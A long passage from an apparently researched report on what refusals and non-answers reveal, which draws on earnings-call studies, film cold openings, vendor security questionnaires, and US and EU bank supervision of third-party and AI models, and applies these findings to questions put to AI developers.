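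People who withhold information don't always foresee how others will react. When participants imagined applying for a job, 70% thought it better to leave a question about drug use blank than to admit using drugs. Other participants, acting as employers, preferred the applicant who admitted it. A developer could make the same mistake by refusing to give a mildly embarrassing answer that would have harmed it less than the refusal did.

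### Dodges that listeners miss

Listeners can hold a non-answer against a speaker only if they notice it. *The Artful Dodger* (2011) reports four experiments by Todd Rogers and Michael Norton in which speakers answered a different question from the one they were asked. When the two questions were similar, listeners often missed the switch and rated the speaker no worse for it. They even preferred a speaker who answered the wrong question fluently to one who answered the right question haltingly. They noticed more dodges when the original question stayed on the screen during the answer.

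In 2026, Google DeepMind gave a general reply about how it vets outside testers. The reply resembles these dodges, whether or not the company intended it as one. Someone who read it without the question could easily take it for a full answer.

People can also misread vague replies. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which senders with middling information sometimes chose vague messages, and receivers did not draw the right conclusions from them.

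### When people under-react and when they over-react

These experiments differ in too many ways to prove why people were too trusting in some and so severe in others, but the differences suggest a possible explanation. In the number game, receivers dealt with one anonymous sender at a time, and to interpret a blank they had the hard task of imagining what senders with each of the five numbers would have done. In the dating and hiring experiments, participants saw a refusal next to somebody else's complete answers, so they could simply prefer the person who seemed more honest, without calculating anything.

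The effect of a non-answer may also depend on who gives it. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* discusses John's work alongside another Harvard study and remarks that withholding information affects individuals and businesses differently. People may take it personally when a potential partner hides something, but expect a company to keep some things to itself.

If this explanation is right, buyers will tend to under-react to a long, friendly reply from a single vendor, especially if they don't reread their question. They will tend to over-react when they compare two vendors' completed forms and one has "declined to answer" where the other has an answer.

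### Counting non-answers on earnings calls

Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) examined real refusals on a much larger scale in *Non-answers during conference calls*, using just over two million questions and replies from US companies' calls between 2002 and 2015. This is the study of managers' replies that Overfelt describes.

Two online workers read each of 1,796 replies and marked any words that amounted to a non-answer, and research assistants settled the disagreements. The researchers then wrote search patterns to find similar phrases, refined them on 1,296 of the replies and tested them on the remaining 500. The error rates they report imply that 71 of those 500 replies were non-answers. The patterns found 56 of them, missed 15 and wrongly flagged 39 other replies. Overall, the patterns classified about 89% of the 500 replies correctly, but flagging nothing would have been correct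 for about 86%.

The software missed the non-answer "We are not at liberty to share that right now" because its list of verbs for disclosing information did not include "share". It wrongly flagged a manager who said "I don't know" while inviting a colleague to speak. It also could not detect that Adobe's chief executive had avoided a question about high software prices in Australia by talking about the importance of another Adobe product.

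With that margin of error, Gow and colleagues find that about 11% of questions get a non-answer, or three to four on a typical call. The rate was steady over the years and varied little by industry, from 9% in energy and materials to 13% in healthcare and telecommunications. Managers refused to answer 8.2% of questions, said they were unable to answer 3.6% and offered to discuss 0.2% after the call. Some replies fell into more than one of these categories.

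### Which questions managers avoid

The subject of a question strongly affected whether it got a non-answer. Gow and colleagues compared questions within the same call, which kept the company, managers and date the same. Questions that named a product or an organisation were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer than other questions, and questions about future performance were about 6 points more likely.

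Competition also made managers more secretive. Gow and colleagues measured competition in four ways and found that companies facing one standard deviation more of it had non-answer rates 0.3 to 1 percentage point higher. To check whether competition was the cause, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict how much Chinese competition each US industry would face. Improvements in Chinese manufacturing increase exports to every rich country, but a US company's habits on earnings calls cannot affect how much China exports to Germany or Japan. Companies in industries with more predicted competition gave more non-answers. This supports Verrecchia's idea that disclosure has a cost, and means that some companies refuse to answer because they have something worth protecting.

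Companies that were about to raise money gave slightly fewer non-answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in share sales, borrowing or private placements was associated with a drop of less than 0.2 percentage points in the rate of non-answers. But before issuing shares or bonds, when an over-optimistic forecast is more likely to lead to a lawsuit, managers became about one percentage point more likely to avoid questions about future performance.

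The collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 provided another test, because credit suddenly became scarce and companies close to failure needed investors' goodwill. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (2019) reports that these companies then gave significantly fewer non-answers and attributes this to their greater need for capital. However, Gow and colleagues no longer found a significant effect when they counted only outright refusals and left out claims not to know.

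In a later version of the paper, Gow and colleagues also report that managers are more likely to avoid questions that are negative in tone, complex or very detailed. Larcker gave Overfelt the example of an analyst who says a company has had little success in research and then asks what is going on. A company followed by hostile analysts may therefore give more non-answers than one followed by friendly analysts, even if its managers are just as open.

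### Whether a non-answer predicts bad results

Gow and colleagues also looked at how profitable the companies later became, which is closer to what a suspicious questioner wants to know. Companies that later became more profitable gave fewer non-answers, as the theory predicts. But after allowing for size, recent performance and several other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in future profitability was associated with a drop of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in the rate of non-answers.

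This gives a rough likelihood ratio. If the average company avoids 11% of questions, one whose future profits are a standard deviation below average avoids at most about 11.4%, and one whose future profits are a standard deviation above average avoids at least about 10.6%. The ratio is therefore at most 1.08, compared with about 7 in the number game. An analyst who knew only that a manager had avoided a question would learn almost nothing about the company's future profits.

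A refusal to answer a well-chosen question should be more informative than that. Gow and colleagues report in the later version that managers tend to avoid questions about performance, but less so when the news is good. The 11% also includes many replies unrelated to bad news. Overfelt describes one in which the chief executive of the drinks company Monster refused to reveal his plans for dealing with a new competitor. Counting every blank on an AI developer's questionnaire would likewise mix refusals prompted by bad news with refusals made for other reasons.

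*Does Silence Speak?* (Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen, 2010), an earlier study that relied on human readers alone, found that managers regularly left questions unanswered. The best predictors included the company's size, age and performance, its risk of being sued and how far the chief executive's pay depended on the share price. According to Gow and colleagues, the earlier study found fewer unanswered questions where share-based pay was a larger part of the total. Their own study found no connection between share-based pay and non-answers in general, but slightly more outright refusals where such pay was a larger part of the total. So it is uncertain how managers' own financial interests affect their openness, even in this well-documented setting.

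### How investors react

Hollander and colleagues found strong evidence that investors treat silence as bad news. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2023), in *Let Me Get Back to You*, reached a similar result. They used machine learning to identify 1,364 three-word phrases that signal a non-answer, then applied the list to earnings calls. Share prices did significantly worse after calls with more non-answers, and implied volatility, a measure of how much investors expect a price to swing, was higher.

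In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking reports about 1.2 million replies from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between 2002 and 2019. He says that non-answers harm a company whatever their type or reason, and that investors then pay more to insure against a further fall in its share price.

A fall in the share price shows how investors interpreted a refusal, but they may have been wrong. A manager might refuse to discuss an excellent product because a competitor could copy it. If investors assume the product is in trouble, the price falls just as it would if they were right. Wöbbeking's remark that the reason for a refusal makes no difference suggests that share prices do fall at some companies where nothing is wrong. The comparison has another weakness, because managers are most evasive when analysts ask harsh questions, and analysts probably ask more of those when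 a company is doing badly. Barth and colleagues compared companies that were otherwise alike, but no such comparison can account for everything investors knew on the day.

The reaction to silence on earnings calls can be consistent with the result of the number game. Receivers in the game lowered their guesses after a blank, from the 3 that they would have guessed knowing nothing to about 2.2, but they were too trusting and didn't lower them enough. Investors could likewise mark a company down and still overvalue it.

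### Confused analysts

*How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts* (Liang and Carrasco Kind, 2025) found the reverse of the pattern we would expect if non-answers clearly signaled bad news to analysts. In that case, analysts would lower their earnings forecasts after a non-answer, and the forecasts would become more accurate and closer together. Analysts ask the questions on these calls, so they should be better than most people at interpreting the replies.

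One study gave two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, the text of 107,564 exchanges between analysts and managers of S&P 500 companies from 2019 to 2024. GPT-4 found non-responses in 14.5% of the exchanges and sorted them by type.

| Type of non-response | Number found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lack of information | 6,895 |
| Promise to return to the question later | 4,465 |
| Refusal without a reason | 2,546 |
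| Irrelevant answer | 1,588 |
| Legal reasons | 401 |

Liang and Carrasco Kind then examined 4,284 calls by 268 companies with complete data. Each additional non-response was associated with a rise in forecast error of about 8% of the average error, and a rise in disagreement among analysts of about 4% of the average. Direct refusals accounted for most of this, while claims to lack information had no detectable effect. Liang and Carrasco Kind conclude that non-responses confuse analysts more than they inform them, because a manager could have many reasons for refusing.

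The labels behind these figures are unreliable. When either model flagged an exchange, the other flagged it only half the time, and GPT-4 gave the same label as before in 76% of repeated trials. But random errors like these usually make a real relationship look weaker, so they probably didn't create the result.

A more serious doubt is that turbulent times could cause both the refusals and the errors. When a company's future is unusually uncertain, managers have more reason to avoid predictions and analysts find them harder to make. Liang and Carrasco Kind compared each company with itself at other times, which rules out lasting differences between companies as the cause, but not a difficult quarter. However, uncertainty should also produce many honest statements that managers don't know, and those replies did not go with bigger errors, which counts against this explanation.

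Refusals may have contained useful information even if they did cause the disagreement. In the number game, silence was strong evidence of a low number, but receivers' guesses were far apart because some understood this and others ignored it. Some analysts may likewise read a refusal correctly while others ignore it.

Investors also seem to have needed more time. After calls with more non-responses, share prices kept drifting in the direction of the earnings news for longer, over a period of up to 60 days. Liang and Carrasco Kind take this as a sign that the information had become harder to process.

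### Films that critics could not see

Researchers can check whether a silence deserved suspicion only if they later see what was withheld. They can do this with films, because anyone can judge a film once it is in cinemas. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they don't, which the trade calls a cold opening.

Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied this practice in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012). According to Jin and colleagues' summary, studios chose cold openings for their lower-quality films, and audiences did not fully infer that these films tended to be worse. The studios' silence was a bad sign, and audiences under-reacted to it, as receivers did in the laboratory.

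The film industry nearly meets the conditions for unraveling. The studio has seen the film, a screening costs little, critics form their own opinions, and rivals would soon see the film anyway. In AI, the closest equivalent to skipping the critics' screening is releasing a model without first letting outside organisations test it. The developer has normally run its own tests and has some idea of what outsiders would find, so the film study is a reason to be suspicious of such a release.

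That suspicion should be weaker than it would be for a film, because outside testing can take weeks and a developer might skip it to release a good model sooner. A model's dangers can also take longer to discover than a film's flaws, which an audience notices within two hours. People can use a model happily for months without discovering that it would help a criminal plan a cyberattack.

### How AI developers differ from managers on a call

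A manager on an earnings call has a few seconds to reply and little chance to look anything up. Gow and colleagues value the calls as evidence partly because the replies are spontaneous. A developer that receives a written questionnaire usually has days or weeks to consult whoever knows the answer. "I don't know" is therefore a weaker excuse on a questionnaire than on a call, unless the developer has no way of finding out. A written refusal is also more likely to reflect a decision by lawyers or senior managers, so it is weaker evidence of what any one employee was trying to hide.

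An offer to answer privately also means something different from an AI vendor than from a manager on an earnings call. Managers rarely make such offers, which doesn't surprise Gow and colleagues, because a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, aims to stop companies from giving selected investors information that others lack. An AI vendor can usually show a customer its test results under a confidentiality agreement. If it offers to do so but never provides the results, that is more suspicious than a refusal to publish them, because fear of competitors no longer explains why it is withholding them.

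AI is highly competitive, and many safety questions touch on how a developer built its product. Based on the evidence from earnings calls, developers with sound models would probably refuse to answer many of these questions. Analysts also see a company's earnings every quarter and can compare them with what managers would not discuss. Buyers of AI rarely receive information that regularly, so they have fewer chances to correct a wrong impression.

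Finally, earnings calls are about profit, and a dangerous model can be profitable. If an AI company's chief executive declined to discuss a safety test, investors might sell the company's shares because they feared a delayed product or a lawsuit, or keep them because they expected any harm to happen to other people.

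## Vendor questionnaires in security and finance

Companies were sending software vendors standard questionnaires long before they bought AI, to avoid handing customers' records to a vendor that could not protect them. Security teams and banks now use the same process for AI products. Security teams usually score a non-answer as a missing protection, whereas US bank supervisors expect banks to treat it as a gap in their own knowledge and to manage the consequences.

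### The forms and their AI questions

A security team sorts vendors by how much damage a breach at each could do, and sends the longest questionnaires to the riskiest. Each vendor answers yes, no or not applicable and attaches evidence, such as an auditor's report. An analyst then compares the answers with the buyer's requirements and lists the gaps. The vendor may promise to close a gap by a certain date, or a manager may accept the risk. If neither happens, the security team can try to stop the purchase.

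Many buyers start from a shared form, such as the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, which the US membership organisation Shared Assessments licenses. According to *SIG Questionnaire*, a guide from Rescana, which sells vendor-risk software, the full version has several hundred questions in about twenty subject areas, and AI has had its own area since the 2025 edition. *SIG 2026*, by the licensee Mitratech, describes AI governance as a standard requirement in the newest edition. In *2026 SIG Workbook Updates*, Shared Assessments announced that it had also linked that edition to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

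The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, publishes a free alternative called the CAIQ. The CSA's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4* (2024) describes it as a set of yes/no questions about controls, which are specific protective measures. Copla's *CAIQ (Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire)*, a guide for vendors, shows how a rule that companies must encrypt stored data becomes the question "Do you encrypt data at rest?"

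In June 2026 the CSA released a new version of its AI questionnaire, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It covers measures such as checks for tampering with a model. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the controls behind the questionnaire now include 13 on model security. Some of these protect a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. The CSA also distinguishes model providers from application providers and customers. A vendor that licenses its model from a developer can therefore assign a control to that developer instead of answering for a system it did not build.

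US universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, announced new questions on privacy and AI with HECVAT version 4. One is whether anyone vetted the data used to train a product's language model. A vendor that licenses its model usually cannot know this.

Most buyers change the questions on industry forms, which makes it harder for vendors to reuse their answers and for buyers to compare replies. For *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, RiskRecon, which sells security ratings, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, surveyed 154 people who assess vendors. Only about 17% used an industry form unchanged. About 42% had modified one, and another 42% or so said they had written their own, though the researchers doubted this.

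### Blanks and "not applicable"

The buyer mostly decides how to treat a blank on all three forms. On a CAIQ, "not applicable" means that the vendor considers a control outside the scope of its service. The form produces no overall score, so the answer has no consequences for the vendor until somebody challenges it. In *SIG EV Questionnaire*, Shared Assessments advertises built-in review tools that help buyers find gaps in a completed SIG, but each buyer decides how serious a gap is.

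HECVAT gives the university a total score and a score for each category. Wolfia's *How to complete a HECVAT* explains that the vendor begins with required questions, which direct it to the parts of the form relevant to its product. A missing section may therefore be proper. The university can also exclude any category from the total. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* gives the example of a product that can process credit cards. A university that will not use that feature can untick the card-security category.

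Reviewers can also override whether the form counts an answer as acceptable and how much weight it gives that answer, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*. Questions marked with an asterisk carry the most weight. In *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, EDUCAUSE reassures vendors that their score is not complete until the university has evaluated their answers against its own policies.

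The choice of rule can greatly change a vendor's result. Suppose the city housing office sends its vendor 20 equally weighted security questions. The vendor answers "yes" to 12, "no" to three and "not applicable" to five.

| How the buyer counts "not applicable" | Score as submitted | Score if the vendor changes its three "no" answers to "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the total | 12 of 15, or 80% | 12 of 12, or 100% |
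| Treats it as a missing control | 12 of 20, or 60% | 12 of 20, or 60% |

If the office leaves these answers out of the score, a vendor can earn a perfect score by hiding its weaknesses. Counting the answers as missing controls removes that incentive, but it also penalises a product that has no card-number protection because it takes no card payments. The office can avoid both problems only by having someone read the vendor's reasons, which takes time.

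Those reasons can be debatable. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, wrote a standing reply to banks that wanted to validate its products under the US supervisors' 2011 guidance on models. *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* said that Proofpoint does not build financial models, so the requirement did not extend to its products. But the supervisors' definition also covered statistical methods with no financial purpose, and a filter that estimates how likely an email is to be malicious could fit it. A bank could reasonably have accepted or rejected Proofpoint's view, but either way the reply would not have helped it judge how well the filter worked.

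Some vendors object to the length of the form. In a 2021 thread titled "HECVAT - Vendor Refusal", on the EDUCAUSE Security Discussion mailing list, a university employee described a vendor that would complete only the short version. The vendor thought the full form was suitable only for the most restricted data, such as medical records and social security numbers, and that the short one was enough for data that was merely "sensitive". This reason is plausible and matches Verrecchia's idea that a seller weighs the cost of answering against the value of the sale. EDUCAUSE has since combined the versions in one file, so a university that wants a quick review can read only the questions with asterisks instead of sending a shorter form.

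### From a gap to a contract term

Few security teams have time to pursue every gap. In the 2020 survey, the typical team had two full-time staff, and the typical workload was 50 vendors a year per person. More than half of respondents said staffing limited what they could do, and 81% said they rarely required vendors to fix anything. If a vendor leaves a question blank, there is therefore a good chance that nobody will ask again.

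Security teams also have more power before a purchase than after it. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), based on 112 responses, reports that 49% of programmes could block a new vendor over security concerns but only 28% could terminate an existing one. If a vendor promises an answer after signing, many security teams will be unable to enforce that promise.

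A buyer can protect itself by adding contract terms that cover the questions a vendor will not answer. If a vendor will not say whether a developer trains its models on customers' data, Loeb & Loeb's note suggests that the customer require the vendor to prohibit such training. A vendor that will not name its suppliers could agree to give notice before changing them. The CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises auditors to check that contracts state the audit requirements for vendors and that someone tracks each finding until it is closed.

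With a contract term, the housing office still won't know what the developer does with its tenants' data, but it can claim compensation if the developer breaks the term and somebody finds out. A vendor's refusal to accept a reasonable term may also be more informative than its failure to answer the original question. It might have skipped the question for lack of time, but it has read the term and decided not to be bound by it.

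### Why so few assessors believe the answers

Writers on vendor risk often quote a figure that only 34% of professionals believe the answers they receive. For example, a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), introduced it with "reports indicate". The figure comes from the 2020 survey by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute.

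Many respondents completed the survey at workshops hosted by RiskRecon's experts. Others came from a trade association and a LinkedIn group, and the organisers offered gift cards, so the respondents were not a random sample of the profession. About two-thirds worked in financial services. RiskRecon also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells ratings that buyers can use alongside questionnaires or instead of them. Its report emphasised that firms that used ratings and other methods as well as questionnaires were more confident.

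The survey found that in 81% of programmes, at least three-quarters of vendors passed the questionnaire with no exceptions, yet only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. The researchers suggest that the questions may be the problem. A vendor can truthfully say that it looks for weaknesses in its software, even if it does so badly. Confidence was about as low whether a form had ten questions or several hundred, so longer forms don't seem to help.

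The share is even lower in the 2024 survey, where 4% of respondents were highly confident that answers reflect a vendor's real security. The 34% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable, because believing an answer is a much weaker condition than being highly confident in it. Whistic's *Tips to Ensure the Accuracy of Your Vendor Risk Data* reports a more favourable result from another collaboration involving RiskRecon, in which more than half of respondents trusted the information from their vendors. Whistic sells software for exchanging questionnaires, so it had a reason to welcome that result.

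When the researchers behind the 2020 survey asked whether a compromised vendor had caused a breach at the respondent's organisation, 9% said yes, 61% said no and 30% preferred not to say. The researchers suspected that the true share was between 10% and 25%. If it was 10%, about 3% of those who declined to answer would have had such a breach, compared with 13% of those who answered. If it was 25%, the figure for those who declined would be 53%. Even specialists in the subject therefore could not tell whether respondents who declined were less likely to have had a breach than those who answered, or about four times as likely.

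ProcessUnity, another software seller, ran a larger survey that also measures impressions of the process. *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) covers organisations on several continents, and nearly half of respondents believed their programmes were mature. The Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* lists 1,465 respondents and describes slow replies from vendors, unfinished repairs and frequent breaches. These results show that the process is frustrating, but not whether the vendors that replied slowly were the ones that suffered the breaches.

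### Answers compared with later insurance claims

Insurers have better evidence, because they have both a customer's answers and its later claims. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers on a security self-assessment with their cyber insurance claims. Clients that reported automatically applying secure settings to servers and other equipment, a practice called hardening, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not.

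Questionnaire answers can therefore predict incidents, but some predict much better than others. Insurers constantly ask about multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code from a phone. Yet Marsh McLennan found that it reduced the likelihood of an incident by a factor of only 1.4, which in the same example would lower the rate from 12% to about 9%. The broker said this was because the measure works only if a company uses it for all its sensitive data and every kind of remote access. A company can answer "yes" even if it uses the measure on only one system.

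The comparison does not prove that hardening prevented the incidents, since a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, so it gains when clients invest in the controls it recommends. The broker compared companies that reported having a control with companies that reported lacking it. It did not measure what happened to companies that left the question blank, so scoring a blank as a "no" still rests on an assumption.

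Insurance applicants also have a stronger reason to be truthful than most vendors do, because an insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the applicant gave a false answer.

### When the answer is false

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in 2022. Its chief executive signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for remote and administrative access. Criminals attacked the company with ransomware that May, a few weeks after the policy began. Travelers then sued in federal court to have the policy declared void from the start, alleging that the company had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on its servers or other systems.

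The two companies agreed to the cancellation in August 2022, so no judge decided whether the answer was false or whether anyone had meant to deceive. Once the manufacturer had answered "yes", Travelers had no reason to ask again or charge more, and the manufacturer learned that it had no cover only after it needed the insurance.

The US defence contractor MORSECORP is a clearer case because it admitted the facts. The Defense Department requires many suppliers to report how fully they have implemented 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement in March 2025.

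A procurement officer who saw only the scores would have preferred MORSECORP to an honest supplier with a score of 60 or one that had reported nothing. Scoring blank answers as failures encourages vendors to reply, but it gives dishonest vendors an advantage over honest ones unless the security team checks some of the "yes" answers.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks have relied for decades on other companies' models to predict which borrowers will default or to value securities, and the sellers often keep their methods secret. Bank supervisors use "model risk" in a narrower sense than AI researchers do, to mean the potential for a model to cause financial harm, for example through bad decisions. Their main guidance from 2011 until 2026 was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text.

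OCC (2011) told banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed a product and what it was for. Vendors were to supply test results and clearly state the model's limitations and assumptions. Banks were also to find out what data the vendor had used and whether it represented their own customers. This amounted to a demanding questionnaire, but the supervisors accepted that a vendor might not reveal its code. If it did not, the bank was to rely more on its own tests and keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor was no longer available.

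The three federal banking agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. It still describes understanding a vendor's model and monitoring its results as sound practice, but it no longer instructs banks to require evidence from the vendor or advises them to prepare for the vendor's departure. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for vendor models among the main changes.

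The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC announced in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

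A bank that licenses a language model therefore has to rely on other guidance. The most useful is the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, which covers any company a bank does business with. The agencies anticipate that a third party may be unable or unwilling to share what a bank asks for. They advise the bank to record what it could not find out, assess the resulting risks and consider how to reduce them. The bank can look for other information, add controls and monitoring, or choose a different supplier.

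Supervisors have since given their examiners more guidance on AI. In September 2026, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework places no new expectations on banks.

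The OCC advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under this approach, a developer's refusal to answer a question can matter a great deal for one use of a model and hardly at all for another. A bank can tolerate knowing little about a model that suggests wording for a memo, because an employee will read the memo before anyone acts on it.

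### What a bank can do without the answer

Suppose a bank wants to use a language model to decide which customer complaints need attention the same day, but the developer will not describe the model's training data. The bank can still run the model on 3,000 complaints that its staff have already sorted and count the mistakes. If the model gets 60 wrong, its error rate on the sample is 2%, and allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%.

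Supervisors call this outcomes analysis, and the bank can add other tests from the 2011 guidance. In benchmarking, it gives the same complaints to a rival model and examines the cases where their outputs differ. In sensitivity analysis, it changes one detail in a complaint at a time. If the model rates a complaint as less urgent when only the customer's name changes, the bank has found a serious fault without seeing any training data.

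The bank can answer its practical question better with these tests than with a description of the training data, but the tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Old complaints also cannot show how the model would respond to a new kind of fraud or to a customer trying to manipulate it.

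The bank can make up for some of this by limiting what the model does. It might let the model move complaints up the queue but never close one, so that a mistake delays a complaint rather than losing it. The 2026 guidance mentions such limits, along with closer monitoring, for when a bank must use a model before it has finished checking it.

Monitoring has to continue after launch. Staff could reread a random sample of complaints each week and record how often they overrule the model. Under the 2011 guidance, a high rate of overrides was a sign that a model needed revision. Monitoring matters more for AI than for older products because a developer can update a hosted model and make the bank's earlier tests out of date. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, includes a change of model among the things banks and regulators need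 to plan for, along with outages, cyberattacks and providers that are hard to replace.

The last substitute is an exit plan. The bank could keep a second model ready, or enough trained staff to sort complaints by hand for a few weeks. This also strengthens the bank's negotiating position, because a developer has less reason to answer a customer that cannot leave.

Testing cannot replace all of a developer's answers. A bank can test how well a model sorts complaints, but the results do not show whether the developer's employees can read the bank's customer data or whether thieves could copy the model. These questions concern the developer's conduct, so the bank needs a reply, an independent audit or a contract that makes the developer pay if something goes wrong.

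### Information as a legal requirement in the EU

The EU gives banks less freedom to accept a gap. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms that use outside technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the provider. The provider must also cooperate with inspections, and the firm must have an exit strategy with an adequate transition period.

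A US bank whose AI developer refuses an audit can document the refusal, add controls and keep using the developer. An EU bank that wants to use the same developer for a critical function cannot lawfully sign a contract without audit rights. The developer must then grant those rights or lose the business, so DORA raises the financial cost of refusing for good and bad developers alike. If an inspection would affect the developer's other customers, the two sides can agree on other forms of assurance.

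The rights DORA gives banks are about whether a service is secure and reliable, so they are much more useful for exposing a poorly run provider than a dangerous model. A bank could inspect a developer's data centre and read its incident records without learning what the developer trained the model on or how often the model gives dangerous advice.

EU authorities can also directly supervise the most important technology providers. They can fine a provider that withholds information up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Their first list of these providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities could therefore question a company that hosts a model more easily than they could question the company that trained it.

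American bankers have mixed feelings about this approach. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) reports on a discussion of vendor oversight that the Consumer Bankers Association held with banks, technology companies and regulators. Participants criticised DORA as too rigid, particularly about subcontractors. But banks also said they relied on the detail in the US guidance in negotiations, because they could cite it as the reason a vendor had to answer. One participant worried about the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from the model guidance, which might reduce that leverage.

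### Banks and foundation model developers

The same report has some of the most direct recent evidence on whether banks can get answers about AI. Its participants said that banks often lack the bargaining power to get the information, audit rights or contractual protections they want from dominant providers, especially in cloud computing and AI infrastructure. The participants included Anthropic and three large banks, JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and PNC, so the complaint is not limited to small banks.

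The evidence is limited because the Consumer Bankers Association did not say who made the comments, count how many requests developers had refused, or list the questions involved. Readers cannot tell whether banks asked for something as simple as a summary of safety tests or as sensitive as training data. The association and its partners also wanted a particular result. They recommended that examiners avoid criticising banks for failing to obtain information that "is not commercially available".

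That recommendation is fair to a bank that has tried everything to get answers, but it could make refusals more common. If examiners stop objecting to gaps, banks will press developers less, and developers will have less reason to prepare answers. A bank would then learn very little from a refusal, as in the hypothetical market where nearly everyone declined.

Small banks are in an even weaker position. The OCC has acknowledged that consolidation among essential providers, including AI providers, can reduce community banks' negotiating power. A community bank, like the small buyer with the $5,000 questionnaire, may learn nothing from a large developer's silence.

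Inexperience explains other non-answers. Participants in the bankers' discussion described young technology companies that responded poorly because they did not know what the law requires banks to ask. According to the report, this can frustrate a bank as much as a large vendor's refusal to cooperate. But the two deserve different responses, because a start-up may give a good answer a week after the bank explains its obligations, while a dominant vendor already understands the question and won't change its reply.

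In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three leading US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank can find out whether it is using a Chinese model, provided its vendors tell it what their products contain. Whether it can control an autonomous system depends partly on safeguards inside the model, and the bank needs the developer's help with those.

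### A missing control or an unknown one

Security teams and bank supervisors would interpret the same unanswered question differently. Suppose a questionnaire asks 100 vendors whether they keep a record of every change to their AI model, a question similar to one ProcessUnity added to its standard questionnaire in March 2026. Of the 80 vendors that keep such a record, 8 leave the question blank, as do 8 of the 20 that don't. A security team that scores every blank as a missing control will be wrong half the time.

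The team's rule can still be sensible. A vendor that keeps the record can prove it with one email, and a wrong score gives it a reason to do so. The question nearly meets the conditions for unraveling, so the team has good grounds for suspicion if the vendor stays silent after a reminder.

Scoring a non-answer as zero works badly when the question is how a developer trained its model. Many good developers have reasons not to answer, and a low score won't persuade them to. If a bank gives every leading developer a zero, it learns nothing about which to choose. It does better to record the gap, test the models on its own work and restrict how it uses whichever one it buys. The danger is that the bank carefully records what it doesn't know while its staff use the model exactly as they would have otherwise.

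## Disclosure by healthcare AI vendors

Hospitals send AI vendors security questionnaires much like the ones banks use. Hospitals also need to know how often a tool is wrong about patients like theirs, which these questionnaires do not cover. Researchers have tallied in some detail what medical AI vendors tell the public, and hospitals have sometimes measured how well a tool worked on their own patients.

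### What radiology vendors publish

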